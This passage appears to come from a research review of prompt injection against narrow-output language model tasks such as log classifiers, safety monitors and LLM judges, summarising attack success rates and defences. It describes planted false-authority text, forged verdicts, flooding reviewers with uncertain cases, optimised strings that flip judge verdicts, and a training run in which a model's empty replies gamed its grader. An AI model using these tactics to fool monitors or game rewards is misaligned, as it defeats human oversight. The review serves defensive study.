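where p_max is the highest probability. Applying this to the rescaled 0.60 gives a confidence of only 0.2, so a rule that sends anything below 0.7 to a person would catch it. But suppose the original probabilities were 0.09 for "benign" and 0.01 for "malicious". Rescaling turns them into 0.90 and 0.10, and the confidence is 0.8. The answer passes the check, although the model still gave 0.90 probability to not answering.

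### Adding an "unsure" option

The obvious remedy is to add "unsure" to the allowed outputs and have the software send those cases to a person. The results for Jev give some support for this kind of escalation. The most effective attack on its handling of harmful requests weakened 19 of 79 correct decisions, and seven of those requests passed. Confidence was low in all seven decisions, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a reviewer would have caught them.

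Even when "None" is a permitted answer, models may not choose it when they should. Lee gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests that none of ten listed tools could handle, in English and in Korean, and included "None" among the permitted answers. In four of the six combinations of model and language, the models chose "None" less often under the constraint than in free generation, by as much as 29.5 percentage points. The constraint did not clearly help in the other two. On requests that did need a tool, it made the models more accurate.

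Models can also abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions that had definite answers. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word had a similar effect. When asked the skipped questions again without the extra option, the models got about 66% right, compared with about 79% on the full set. The models therefore tended to choose "Unknown" on harder questions, but they could answer most of the questions they skipped.

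An attacker can exploit the "unsure" option in different ways, depending on how the software handles uncertain cases. If the software lets them through, confusing the model works as well as persuading it. If it blocks them, someone could use confusing text to get another person's message blocked. Sending them to human reviewers is safer, but reviewers have limited time. Suppose they can check 200 cases a day and normally receive 100. An attacker who adds 5,000 confusing entries could hide one real intrusion among them. If the reviewers choose cases at random, they have about a 4% chance of checking the intrusion that day.

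*ConfGuard* (2026) demonstrated the flooding attack on a safety monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. An attacker who could alter sensor readings made the agent abstain on 96% of queries. The agent took no wrong action, but human planners had to handle nearly every query themselves. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes earlier attacks that achieved a similar effect by poisoning a model's training data. Flooding is at least easy to notice, because a sudden rise in "unsure" answers alerts the operator, whereas a single confusing entry would not.

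### Do format limits make models worse at reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the debate with tests of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Strict formats often reduced accuracy on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, but often improved it on classification. One cause of the lower accuracy was the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning on a word puzzle, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

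Kurt replied that the study used different prompts for the structured and free-form tests, and that some of the structured prompts didn't tell the model what format to use. He reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on each, raising accuracy from 77% to 78%, 73% to 77% and 41% to 44%. His company has an interest in the result, and he reran only one model, but his criticism of the prompts is sound.

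Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss for the same Claude model, whose accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for a detailed JSON answer. Much of the disagreement probably comes from answer length, since Fan's format required many fields and the model often ran out of tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the JSON format. The stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of only seven questions.

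In Fan's test most relevant to a bare verdict, GPT-4o mini had to submit its answer through a forced tool call. It wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The loss would probably be smaller on a task such as spotting spam, where a model may need few intermediate steps.

Constrained decoding can make very small models less accurate even on simple tasks. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Its output was always valid, with or without a mask, but the mask reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the model recorded a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes but got everything else right, and a calendar program would have accepted the entry.

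Letting the model write freely before the constraint applies recovers most of these losses. In Fan's tests, this restored 80% of the lost accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues used one call to answer and another to reformat, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) need only one call. Their model reasons until it produces a trigger token, and the software then turns on the constraint.

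### Reasoning before a verdict

A safety classifier can become more accurate on average and still catch fewer attacks. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 8B model to label text safe or unsafe. The model was more accurate overall when it reasoned before giving the label. But when the researchers set the threshold so that no more than 1% of safe texts were flagged, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without.

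Reasoning tended to push the scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one example from an untrained version, the score for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% unsafe as the reasoning continued. When many harmless texts score that high, the threshold has to be even higher to avoid flagging them, so the classifier misses more unsafe texts. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of both on a related task, checking answers for unsupported claims.

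These errors occurred without an attacker trying to manipulate the reasoning. Reasoning might help a model recognise a planted instruction, but it is also open-ended text that the instruction can influence, and masking the final label does not undo that influence. If the developer discards the reasoning, the attacker cannot get any text out but can still cause a wrong label.

### Who controls the grammar

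The developer has to control the grammar, the question, the meaning of each label and any thresholds. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could not change the questions or thresholds, and Costa and colleagues assumed that the system's configuration was trustworthy. If attackers can edit these, they decide what counts as a permitted answer, and the guarantee no longer protects the developer.

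This can happen by accident when software builds its list of answers from outside material. If an email assistant can return the name of any folder in a shared workspace, anyone who can create a folder can add an allowed answer and put an instruction to the model in the folder's name. The developer can avoid this by having the model return a fixed code for each folder, though the model still should not treat untrusted folder names as instructions. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* describes systems that change the grammar while the model is writing. Every source of those changes also has to be trustworthy.

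In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) showed that an attacker can lead models to produce unsafe content by supplying the output format. A service that lets users choose the format should therefore check the output as carefully as it would check free text.

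## Experiments that give one model both narrow and open tasks

Success rates from separate studies can differ because of the model, the inputs or the attacks, as well as the task. A few experiments remove some of these differences by giving the same model both narrow and open-ended tasks. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the closest of these to the log example, Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, read security logs and do one of three tasks: label the log, summarise it, or recommend a response.

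### The same kind of log, three jobs

For each condition the researchers used 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded an attack. In each of those 120, they planted text in one field that an outsider controls. The text was a direct order to ignore the task, a false claim of authority, formatting that imitated a finished verdict, or an order disguised as encoded data.

They also compared four levels of defence:

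- no defence
- structured prompting, which puts tags around each field and warns the model that the contents are data
- structured prompting plus a filter that removes suspicious phrases
- structured prompting plus a limit on the output, such as three permitted labels or three pre-written recommendations

Four attacks, four defences and three jobs make 48 conditions. Each cell below shows the average success rate of the four attacks, followed by the rate for whichever attack worked best.

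| Defence | Label | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% / 68% | 38% / 96% | 21% / 39% |
| Structured prompting | 8% / 17% | 31% / 75% | 13% / 37% |
| Structured prompting and filter | 11% / 22% | 19% / 35% | 9% / 21% |
| Structured prompting and limited output | 12% / 33% | 16% / 38% | 8% / 20% |

On both measures, summaries were the easiest to corrupt. But the averages understate the risk for every job, because two of the four attacks hardly worked on anything and a real attacker would drop them. Once the output was limited, the best attack on labels did almost as well as the best attack on summaries. The five-point gap is within the margin of error, about seven to nine points for each rate.

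Which task was easier to corrupt also depended on the attack. Without defences, false claims of authority worked better against the narrow task, getting 68% of malicious logs labelled benign while corrupting 49% of summaries. Forged formatting corrupted 96% of summaries but got only 17% of malicious logs labelled benign.

Pandey and Bhujang do not report how the model handled malicious logs with nothing planted in them, but two of the attacks provide a rough baseline. The model never labelled a malicious log benign in response to direct or disguised orders, so it seems to have recognised these intrusions reliably when the planted text had no effect. Each condition also included 80 harmless logs to expose a defence that calls everything malicious, but the results cover only the malicious logs and so give no false positive rate.

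### Limiting the answers

As described, the second and fourth rows of the table differ only in the limit on the output. Adding the limit lowered the average attack success rate from 31% to 16% on summaries and from 13% to 8% on recommendations, but raised it from 8% to 12% on labels. All of that rise came from false claims of authority, which fooled the model on 15% of malicious logs without the limit and 33% with it, or about 18 and 40 logs out of 120. The success rate of forged formatting barely changed, from 17% to 16%.

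Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model reads the false claim before it chooses a label, and that when it has only two choices, its deference to authority leads it to choose "benign" more often. The first part is true but cannot explain the rise, since the model read the same claims under structured prompting alone. The second part doesn't fit the design, which had three labels, "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious", so a model in doubt could downgrade a log without clearing it. It did this with fewer than 8% of logs in every labelling condition.

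The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because the researchers applied the limit after the model had generated its reply. If the prompt was otherwise the same, the model should have written nearly the same replies in both conditions, and the extra errors must have arisen when the software turned those replies into labels. For example, the software might have assigned the label "benign" to a reply that repeated the false claim and then called the log suspicious. The researchers do not describe this conversion, or say whether the prompt in the limited condition also listed the permitted labels, which could have changed the replies by itself. Constrained decoding would not obviously produce the rise in errors either, because a mask does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two single-token labels.

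The recommendation task slightly supports the deference theory. When the model had to answer with one of three pre-written sentences, the success rate of false authority rose from 11% to 20%, while that of forged formatting fell from 37% to 10%. False authority therefore worked better under the restriction in two of the three tasks, although the increase in this one could be chance. The results also come from a single older model, so they are weak evidence of how current models treat such claims.

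A summary that has to match a template can fail in fewer ways than a free-form one, and choosing the template is itself a narrow judgment. Some of the drop from 31% to 16% on summaries therefore probably happened because fewer bad answers were possible, not because the model was harder to fool, though the defender benefits either way.

### A password game with randomly assigned tasks

The log study used a fixed set of planted texts, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. Players could do this in the password game run by Pfister and colleagues, who collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions over five weeks. The game assigned players at random to a model and to one of three setups, so differences in skill or persistence should average out between the setups.

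| Average levels solved | General assistant | Summariser | Topic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.95 | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.50 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 1.37 |

The summariser was the hardest to beat with every model. The benefit of confining a chatbot to one topic depended more on the model. With GPT-4o mini, players solved 25% fewer levels against the confined chatbot than against the general assistant, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo they solved only 7% fewer.

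The results from the last level seem to contradict this. That level combined a detailed defensive prompt, a keyword filter and a second model call that checked the reply. Of the players who reached it, 2.9% beat the general assistant, 6.3% beat the summariser and 6.4% beat the topic chatbot, so the narrow setups look about twice as easy to beat.

But the players who reached the last level were no longer a random sample, because they had to solve all the earlier levels first. Of all players, 24.4% did so against the general assistant, 15.7% against the topic chatbot and only 6.3% against the summariser. The narrow setups had already removed most of the weaker players. Suppose 1,000 people play each setup, and the same seven could beat the last level in any setup. Against the general assistant, those seven are among 244 who reach it, so 2.9% succeed. Against the summariser, they are among 63,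 so 11% succeed, although the last level is equally hard in both.

Working out the pass rate at each stage, among players who had got that far, shows the effect building up:

| Stage | General assistant | Summariser | Topic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defended level | 70% | 29% | 45% |
| All three middle levels | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| Combined defence | 2.9% | 6.3% | 6.4% |

The first row is the most trustworthy comparison because a similar share of players in every setup, 86% to 89%, had passed the undefended opening level. Counting everyone who started also preserves the random assignment. By that measure, 0.7% of players beat the general assistant's last level, 0.4% the summariser's and 1.0% the topic chatbot's. There were about 15,400 players in total, so each of these figures represents a few dozen people at most, which is too few to rank the setups.

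The opening level also suggests that a narrow instruction does little by itself. The summariser's prompt on that level contained one example and an instruction to summarise the user's text in one sentence. 88% of players got the password, compared with 89% for a general assistant with no instructions to protect it. The next level kept the summariser's instruction and added two examples in which it described a question instead of answering it, including a question that asked for the password. Only 29% of the remaining players got through, even though the prompt still contained no order to keep the password secret. Those two examples seem to have protected the model far more than the narrow instruction did.

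They also make the setups harder to compare, since the general assistant at that level had an explicit order to guard the password and no examples. The keyword filters also differed. The topic chatbot's filter blocked any message that did not mention wizards, the chatbot's permitted subject, and a player could satisfy it by adding a word. Pfister and colleagues measured the effect of their defences on ordinary users only for the general assistant, so how narrowing the task affects those users is unknown. They work for Lakera, a company that sells AI security and runs the game, but they have published the data.

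### Hijacking a classifier and flipping its label

In all three of the game's setups, the model could reply with any text, and the attacker won by getting it to leak a secret. An attacker facing a classifier could instead try to make the model abandon classification and do something else, or make it return the wrong label. An older benchmark, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), makes it possible to separate these two goals. It gave ten models five classification tasks and two open-ended ones. The classification tasks were to detect spam, hate speech, sentiment, duplicate sentences, and whether one sentence follows from another. The open-ended tasks were to correct grammar and to summarise.

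Each of the seven tasks served as both the developer's task and the attacker's planted task, giving 49 pairs. The main measure, the matching rate, is how closely the model's reply under attack agreed with its reply when asked to do the attacker's task directly. With no defence, the strongest attack's matching rate averaged 78% against classification tasks and the same against open-ended ones. The rate for each of the seven tasks was between 76% and 80%.

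This tie is weak evidence about real classifiers, because a program reading the model's output would reject many of the hijacked replies. If planted text makes a spam filter write a summary, a program that accepts only "spam" or "not spam" will reject it. Liu and colleagues (2023) tested such a check with GPT-4. On average, it missed about 2% of attacks that planted a different task in a classifier's input, but 96% of attacks that planted the same task with a different correct answer. It missed every attack on summaries and grammar correction, where any text could be a valid reply. The check also wrongly rejected 13% of clean inputs in hate speech detection and 6% in spam detection.

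The attack flipped a label by adding a second text whose correct label was the one the attacker wanted and getting the model to classify that text instead. The benchmark also includes five defences that rewrite the prompt or the data. The table shows the average matching rates for GPT-4.

| Defence | Classifier made to do another task | Classifier's label flipped | Summariser made to do any planted task |
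|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Paraphrase the data | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| Break up rare words | 41% | 70% | 52% |
| Put quotation marks around the data | 51% | 80% | 84% |
| Repeat the task after the data | 44% | 85% | 83% |
| Warn the model about planted instructions | 31% | 72% | 85% |

All five defences protected the classifiers better against a change of task than against a flipped label, probably because a request to classify a second message does not conflict with reminders to keep classifying. The model can follow the developer's instruction but apply it to the wrong text. A flipped label was more likely than a hijacked summary under two of the defences, about as likely under another two, and less likely under the warning. Paraphrasing worked best, but it reduced GPT-4's average performance on clean inputs by 14 points and made it useless at correcting grammar.

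The middle column somewhat overstates the attacker's success because ordinary mistakes also count as flipped labels. GPT-4 mislabelled about 15% of clean inputs on average across the five classification tasks, which is too few to account for rates of 70% to 85%.

The benchmark is better evidence for this pattern than for how vulnerable models are today. Its strongest attack includes a direct order to ignore the task. On its own, such an order never changed a label in the log study, although a simulator that Pandey and Bhujang had built from earlier research on prompt injection predicted it would work 92% of the time on an undefended classifier. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested existing defences on more varied tasks and with adaptive attacks, and found them less successful than their inventors had reported. *PIArena*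 (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing attacks and defences, describes the same shortfall.

### Training a model for one task

A developer can also narrow the model itself. Language models first learn to continue text and later learn to follow instructions, in a stage called instruction tuning. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model without instruction tuning would not obey planted instructions. They trained a separate copy of davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had not been instruction-tuned, for each of seven tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the example answers, using only inputs without planted instructions, and 400 or fewer examples were enough for each task.

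Jatmo also tested ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo, without any special training, on three classification or rating tasks and four tasks that produced free text. The narrow tasks were clearly not safer. When the planted text came at the start or end of the input, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time on every task. When it came in the middle, the best attack succeeded on 89% of inputs for sentiment and 84% for toxic comments. The rates for the open-ended tasks ranged from 12% for describing code to 93% for summarising reviews.

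After the training, the average success rate of the best attacks fell from 87% to under 0.5%, and the quality of the answers stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The few successful attacks were all on summarising. But an attack counted as successful only if the model printed one particular word, unrelated to the task, and nothing else. A check for valid labels would have stopped the same attack on a classifier. Piet and colleagues did not test whether planted text could change "toxic" to "not toxic", though they point out that an attacker can force a false answer in a valid form. They also say Jatmo does not defend against adversarial examples, which can flip a label without giving the model any instruction.

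Two years later, Suri and McCrae tested the same idea against stronger attacks in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). They trained three small models, none of them instruction-tuned, to summarise product reviews. They used a modified version of HouYi, a tool that combines and varies planted instructions, to produce 72 prompts for each of two goals. One goal was to make the model add a fixed word to the end of the summary, and the other was to make it give the current date.

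| Model | Overlap with reference summaries | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (instruction-tuned) | 0.88 | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the last row, had the same training on review summaries as the other three models, and every attack still worked on it. Training it on one narrow task did not remove its ability to follow instructions. Jatmo's protection therefore seems to come mainly from starting with a model that was never taught to follow instructions, as Piet and colleagues had expected. That protection is partial, because such models still learn some instruction-following from the tutorials and other instructional text in their original training data. Attacks were especially likely to succeed when the planted text mixed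 languages or mentioned programming.

Suri and McCrae conclude that models that summarise better are also easier to hijack. The three small models fit this pattern, but three models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score adds little evidence, because that model also wrote the reference summaries for the training data and, unlike the others, is instruction-tuned. The attack success rates may also be slightly too high, because any reply containing something like a date counted as a success for the second goal. The re-examination did not include a classification task, so it does not show how well Jatmo protects a label.

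The method is also awkward to use because it needs a new model for every task and a starting model without instruction tuning, which many companies do not offer. Some of the same researchers later tried to get a similar benefit from a general-purpose model in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues), which separates the developer's prompt from the user's data.

### Changing only the form of the answer

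An experiment to test output format alone would need to keep the model, the input and the question the same. Researchers could ask the model whether a log shows an attack, and compare its replies in prose, with a label that the prompt requests, and with a label that a mask enforces. They would score only the verdict, so that an omission or a softer tone in the prose did not also count as successful subversion. The log study comes closest to this, but limiting the output also changed what counted as a corrupted summary, and may have changed the prompt.

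The experiment would need adaptive attacks, with the same effort spent on each format. Using the same planted texts for both could make either format look safer, because false authority and forged formatting affected labels and summaries so differently. The experiment would also have to score the harmless logs, since a format that makes the model output "malicious" more often would appear to resist attacks.

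Such a test also needs about 880 attacked logs per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 8% and 12% at the 5% significance level, if each format gets its own logs. The log study had 120 logs per condition, which was enough to detect a jump as large as the one from 15% to 33%, but not the smaller differences between most of its conditions.

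## Language models as judges of text written by an interested party

In the log study, the attacker controlled one field of each log. The author of an essay or a code change controls every word of it, and often has a reason to mislead the model judging it, because a good mark benefits them. The model's output is narrow, such as a score from 1 to 10, a choice between two texts, or a decision to accept or reject, but its input can run to thousands of words.

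Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, screen unsafe text, review code and train other models. In training, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is then the interested party, because training pushes it towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the answers get better.

### Kinds of attack

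*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and sorts attacks on judges by whether they happen during or after training. The table gives some of the largest effects it reports.

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 1% of the judge's training examples | The attacker's score triples |
| Altered grading criteria | The rubric | Accuracy on harmlessness falls by up to 27.9% |
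| Planted text refined by automated search | One of the texts under comparison | The attacker's text wins 89–99% of the time |
| Symbols inserted into words | The text under judgment | One safety judge's detection rate falls from 71.9% to 3.5% |

An ordinary author can use only the last two. The symbol attack was much weaker on most judges and lowered detection by 12% on average. The rubric attack is harder to notice than its position in the table suggests, because the altered rubrics still did well on standard tests and independent evaluators rated them above the originals.

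Al Masoud and colleagues also report that the wording of the judge's instructions can change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The figure comes from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), in which Li, Xu and colleagues asked small open models to choose between a reference translation and one that contained an attack. They tried each pair in both orders and counted every failure to choose the reference as a success for the attacker. Their table averages the results for three attacks.

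| Judge | Arena-Hard instructions | Google Vertex instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 43% | 1% |

The largest gap is 42 points, for Llama, so the review's figure is about right as an average. For a single attack, the gap was as wide as 0% to 73%.

No set of instructions was safest for every model. The researchers list the same components for the Arena-Hard and Google Vertex instructions, except that Arena-Hard adds a step in which the judge first writes its own answer. Llama was far safer with the Arena-Hard version, but Mistral was less safe. The optimised instructions came from an automatic search that used OpenChat as the judge. Li and colleagues say that these instructions consistently beat the existing ones, but OpenChat itself did slightly worse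 with them. Developers therefore have to test the exact combination of model and instructions they will use.

The same study tested standard precautions against attacks on translation scores, which succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. Putting markers around the submitted text, or repeating the judge's task after it, left the rate between 61% and 64%. A second model that looked for attacks reduced the rate to 27%, but also rejected a third of the harmless answers.

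### Attacking the verdict or the justification

Many judges write a justification as well as a verdict, and an attacker can target either. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) compared these two attacks on two small open models that picked the better of two chatbot answers. The researchers added a short string to one answer and refined the string with GCG, a search method that uses a model's internals.

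The verdict attack looked for a string that maximised

P(attacked answer wins) − P(other answer wins).

This is the margin with its sign reversed and with probabilities in place of their logarithms. The justification attack maximised

P(approving words) − P(disapproving words) + P(attacked answer wins),

where the first two terms add up the probabilities of many separate words, such as "accurate" or "irrelevant", appearing in the justification.

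| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5 3B | Falcon3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| A successful string with its tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| A hand-written appeal | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Justification attack | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver, an earlier method | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Verdict attack | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The two controls at the top show that the attacks did more than distract the judge with extra text. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that the verdict attack worked best because its objective is simpler and more direct.

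That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the experiment favours the verdict attack. Both attacks were measured by the share of verdicts they flipped. The verdict attack optimised only for flipping verdicts, while the justification attack also optimised for approving words, which did not count towards its percentage. Suppose a change to the string raises the attacked answer's chance of winning by 5 points but lowers the combined score for approving words by 10. The verdict attack would keep the change, but the justification attack would reject it.

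A fairer test would also count how often each attack turned the justification in the attacker's favour, which the researchers did not measure. To test the role of complexity, they could add the same number of irrelevant terms to the verdict attack's objective and see whether its success rate fell to about 15%.

The result agrees with the earlier finding on Llama 2, where attacks worked better when they targeted a yes-or-no approximation of the refusal decision. A single binary target gives an automated search a clear measure of progress. But both results depend on access to the model's internals or token probabilities, which an author submitting an essay would rarely have. Attack success rates also vary greatly between studies. JudgeDeceiver flipped under a quarter of the verdicts here, but Al Masoud and colleagues' review reports 89–99% for the same method.

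### How often verdicts change

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested larger judges on four tasks, with 50 examples for each combination of judge, task and attack. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison, and they also report verdict changes separately. The table shows two of their four attacks. One is a direct order to the judge, and the other is a longer passage that leads up to the order with relevant-looking text.

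| Judge | Direct order: any success | Direct order: verdict changed | Longer passage: any success | Longer passage: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 41.2% | 67.7% | 49.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 29.1% | 67.4% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 43.2% | 47.8% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 18.5% | 41.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 16.9% | 38.5% | 20.3% |

An automated search that adjusted the attack to the judge's responses did better still, changing 24.1% of Claude 3 Opus's verdicts and 53.7% of the larger Gemma model's. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that comparative verdicts are harder to manipulate than scores. This can't be established from the table, because changing the verdict is one of the two ways an attack can succeed, so verdict changes can't be more common than successes overall. They also don't make clear whether the verdict percentages cover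 all attacks or only successful ones.

The type of question also mattered. The direct order succeeded 63.4% of the time when the judge predicted which answer people would prefer, and 38.9% of the time in code review. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when judges compared responses. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the judge failed to choose the reference 69.6% of the time for summaries, but only 28–31% of the time for mathematics, logic and factual recall. The set of possible answers was the same in all of these comparisons. A judge with a clear standard of correctness probably has larger margins than one weighing style and relevance.

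In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, a committee of seven models of mixed design reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 19.3%, from an average of 56.2% against single judges. Majority voting alone doesn't explain this, because an attack that independently fooled each of seven judges 56% of the time would win the vote more than 56% of the time. The more likely reason is that an attack tuned to one model often fails on others. Adaptive attacks that succeeded on open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about 35% of the time. An attacker who could tune the text against the whole committee might do better.

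GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now old models, but newer ones have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 82.8% for seven attacks on GPT-5's scores, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. Their measure, however, is generous to the attacker. For each text they calculate

adjusted gain = (change in score / 10) − (change in measured quality),

and any result above zero is a success. If an attack damages a translation slightly and the score stays at 7, the attack succeeds. GPT-5's average adjusted gain was 0.118, or about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b did worse, with a success rate of 92.1% and an average gain of about 2.6 points. More recently, false claims also misled GPT-6 Astra in the phishing tests described earlier.

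### Scores and comparisons

The claim that comparisons are safer than scores goes back to a 2024 paper by Raina and colleagues. As Al Masoud and colleagues describe it, Raina's team used a small model to search for phrases that would raise the score of any text. Phrases as short as four words led larger models, including GPT-3.5, to give top scores whatever the quality of the text. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool.

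The review's explanation is that a comparison gives the attacker competing objectives. To raise a score, a phrase only has to push the judge towards one number. In a comparison, the attacker wants the judge to answer "first" or "second" depending on where the attacker's text appears, so the same phrase has to push the judge in opposite directions. This advantage comes from the attacker not knowing the order, not from the judge having two possible answers instead of ten.

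Attacks designed for comparisons weaken their advantage over scores. JudgeDeceiver, for instance, searches for strings that work in every position. In Li and colleagues' tests on translation, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against scores and 51.1% against comparisons. The two rates use different definitions of success, though, and the comparisons under attack were on average no better than random choice, which would fail to pick the reference 50% of the time.

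Comparing more texts at once also seems to help. With OpenChat as the judge, the attacked text won less often as the number of candidates rose from two to ten, with the sharpest drop between two and three. Chance explains some of that drop, because a random choice would pick the attacked text half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

### One overall grade or several criteria

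A developer can also replace an overall grade with a checklist of narrower questions. Suppose an answer must pass five yes-or-no checks, and a bad answer that should fail all five contains an attack that flips each check 40% of the time. As with votes, the benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the bad answer passes about 1% of the time (0.4^5), but if the attack always flips either all five checks or none, it passes 40% of the time. When one model answers all five questions after reading the same text, the true rate may be closer to 40%.

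Li and colleagues tested Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge, a commercial service that returns scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, and an overall score. Standard attacks barely moved the scores of the answer they examined, and an automated search guided by the returned scores didn't raise them reliably. But when the researchers padded the answer the search produced with irrelevant text and left its errors in place, the average of the five scores ranged from about 3 to about 8, depending on the length. At least three of the five scores must have risen to move the average that far, so in this test separate criteria did not limit the attack to one or two scores.

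The overall score ranged from about 4 to 8, and from about 1 to 8 on a second version of the service, PAI-Judge-Plus. Longer padding did not always raise the score, so an attacker would have to find a length that worked. The researchers told Alibaba about the weakness before publishing. The test used a single answer, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. It also used graded criteria, and a checklist of strict yes-or-no questions might behave differently.

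### Judges that accept empty answers

The narrowest judges in this literature read a question, a reference answer and a submitted answer, and decide yes or no whether the two answers match. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a weakness in these judges when a training run went wrong. The model had stopped solving problems, and 94% of its replies contained only the same short opening phrase. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked about 90% of the replies correct.

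They then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark or a phrase that announces a solution without giving one. The table shows how often each judge accepted these answers across five sets of questions, and its highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer on any one set. The last four judges were trained specifically for grading.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
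|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

In their review, Al Masoud and colleagues say that many models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, had rates of 80–90%. None of those three exceeded 58% in the original results.

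Even so, these errors are hard to excuse, because the judge was given the correct answer, could reply only yes or no, and was told to answer no when a solution was unclear or incomplete. The empty answers contained no instructions or false claims. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the submitted answer. A capable model's solution would match the reference, so the model would answer yes.

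They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the two answers to compare. They also tested whether it helped to have the judge reason before giving its verdict and to take the majority verdict from five attempts. The table shows results averaged over the five sets of questions.

| Judge | Verdict only | Reasoning, then a vote | Verdict only, no question |
|---|---|---|---|
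| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 40% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 51% | 12% |

Reasoning and voting made the smaller judge three times as likely to accept an empty answer. They helped the larger judge overall, but on school arithmetic its rate of accepting empty answers rose from 88% to 96%. Because the researchers changed both at once, the results don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting.

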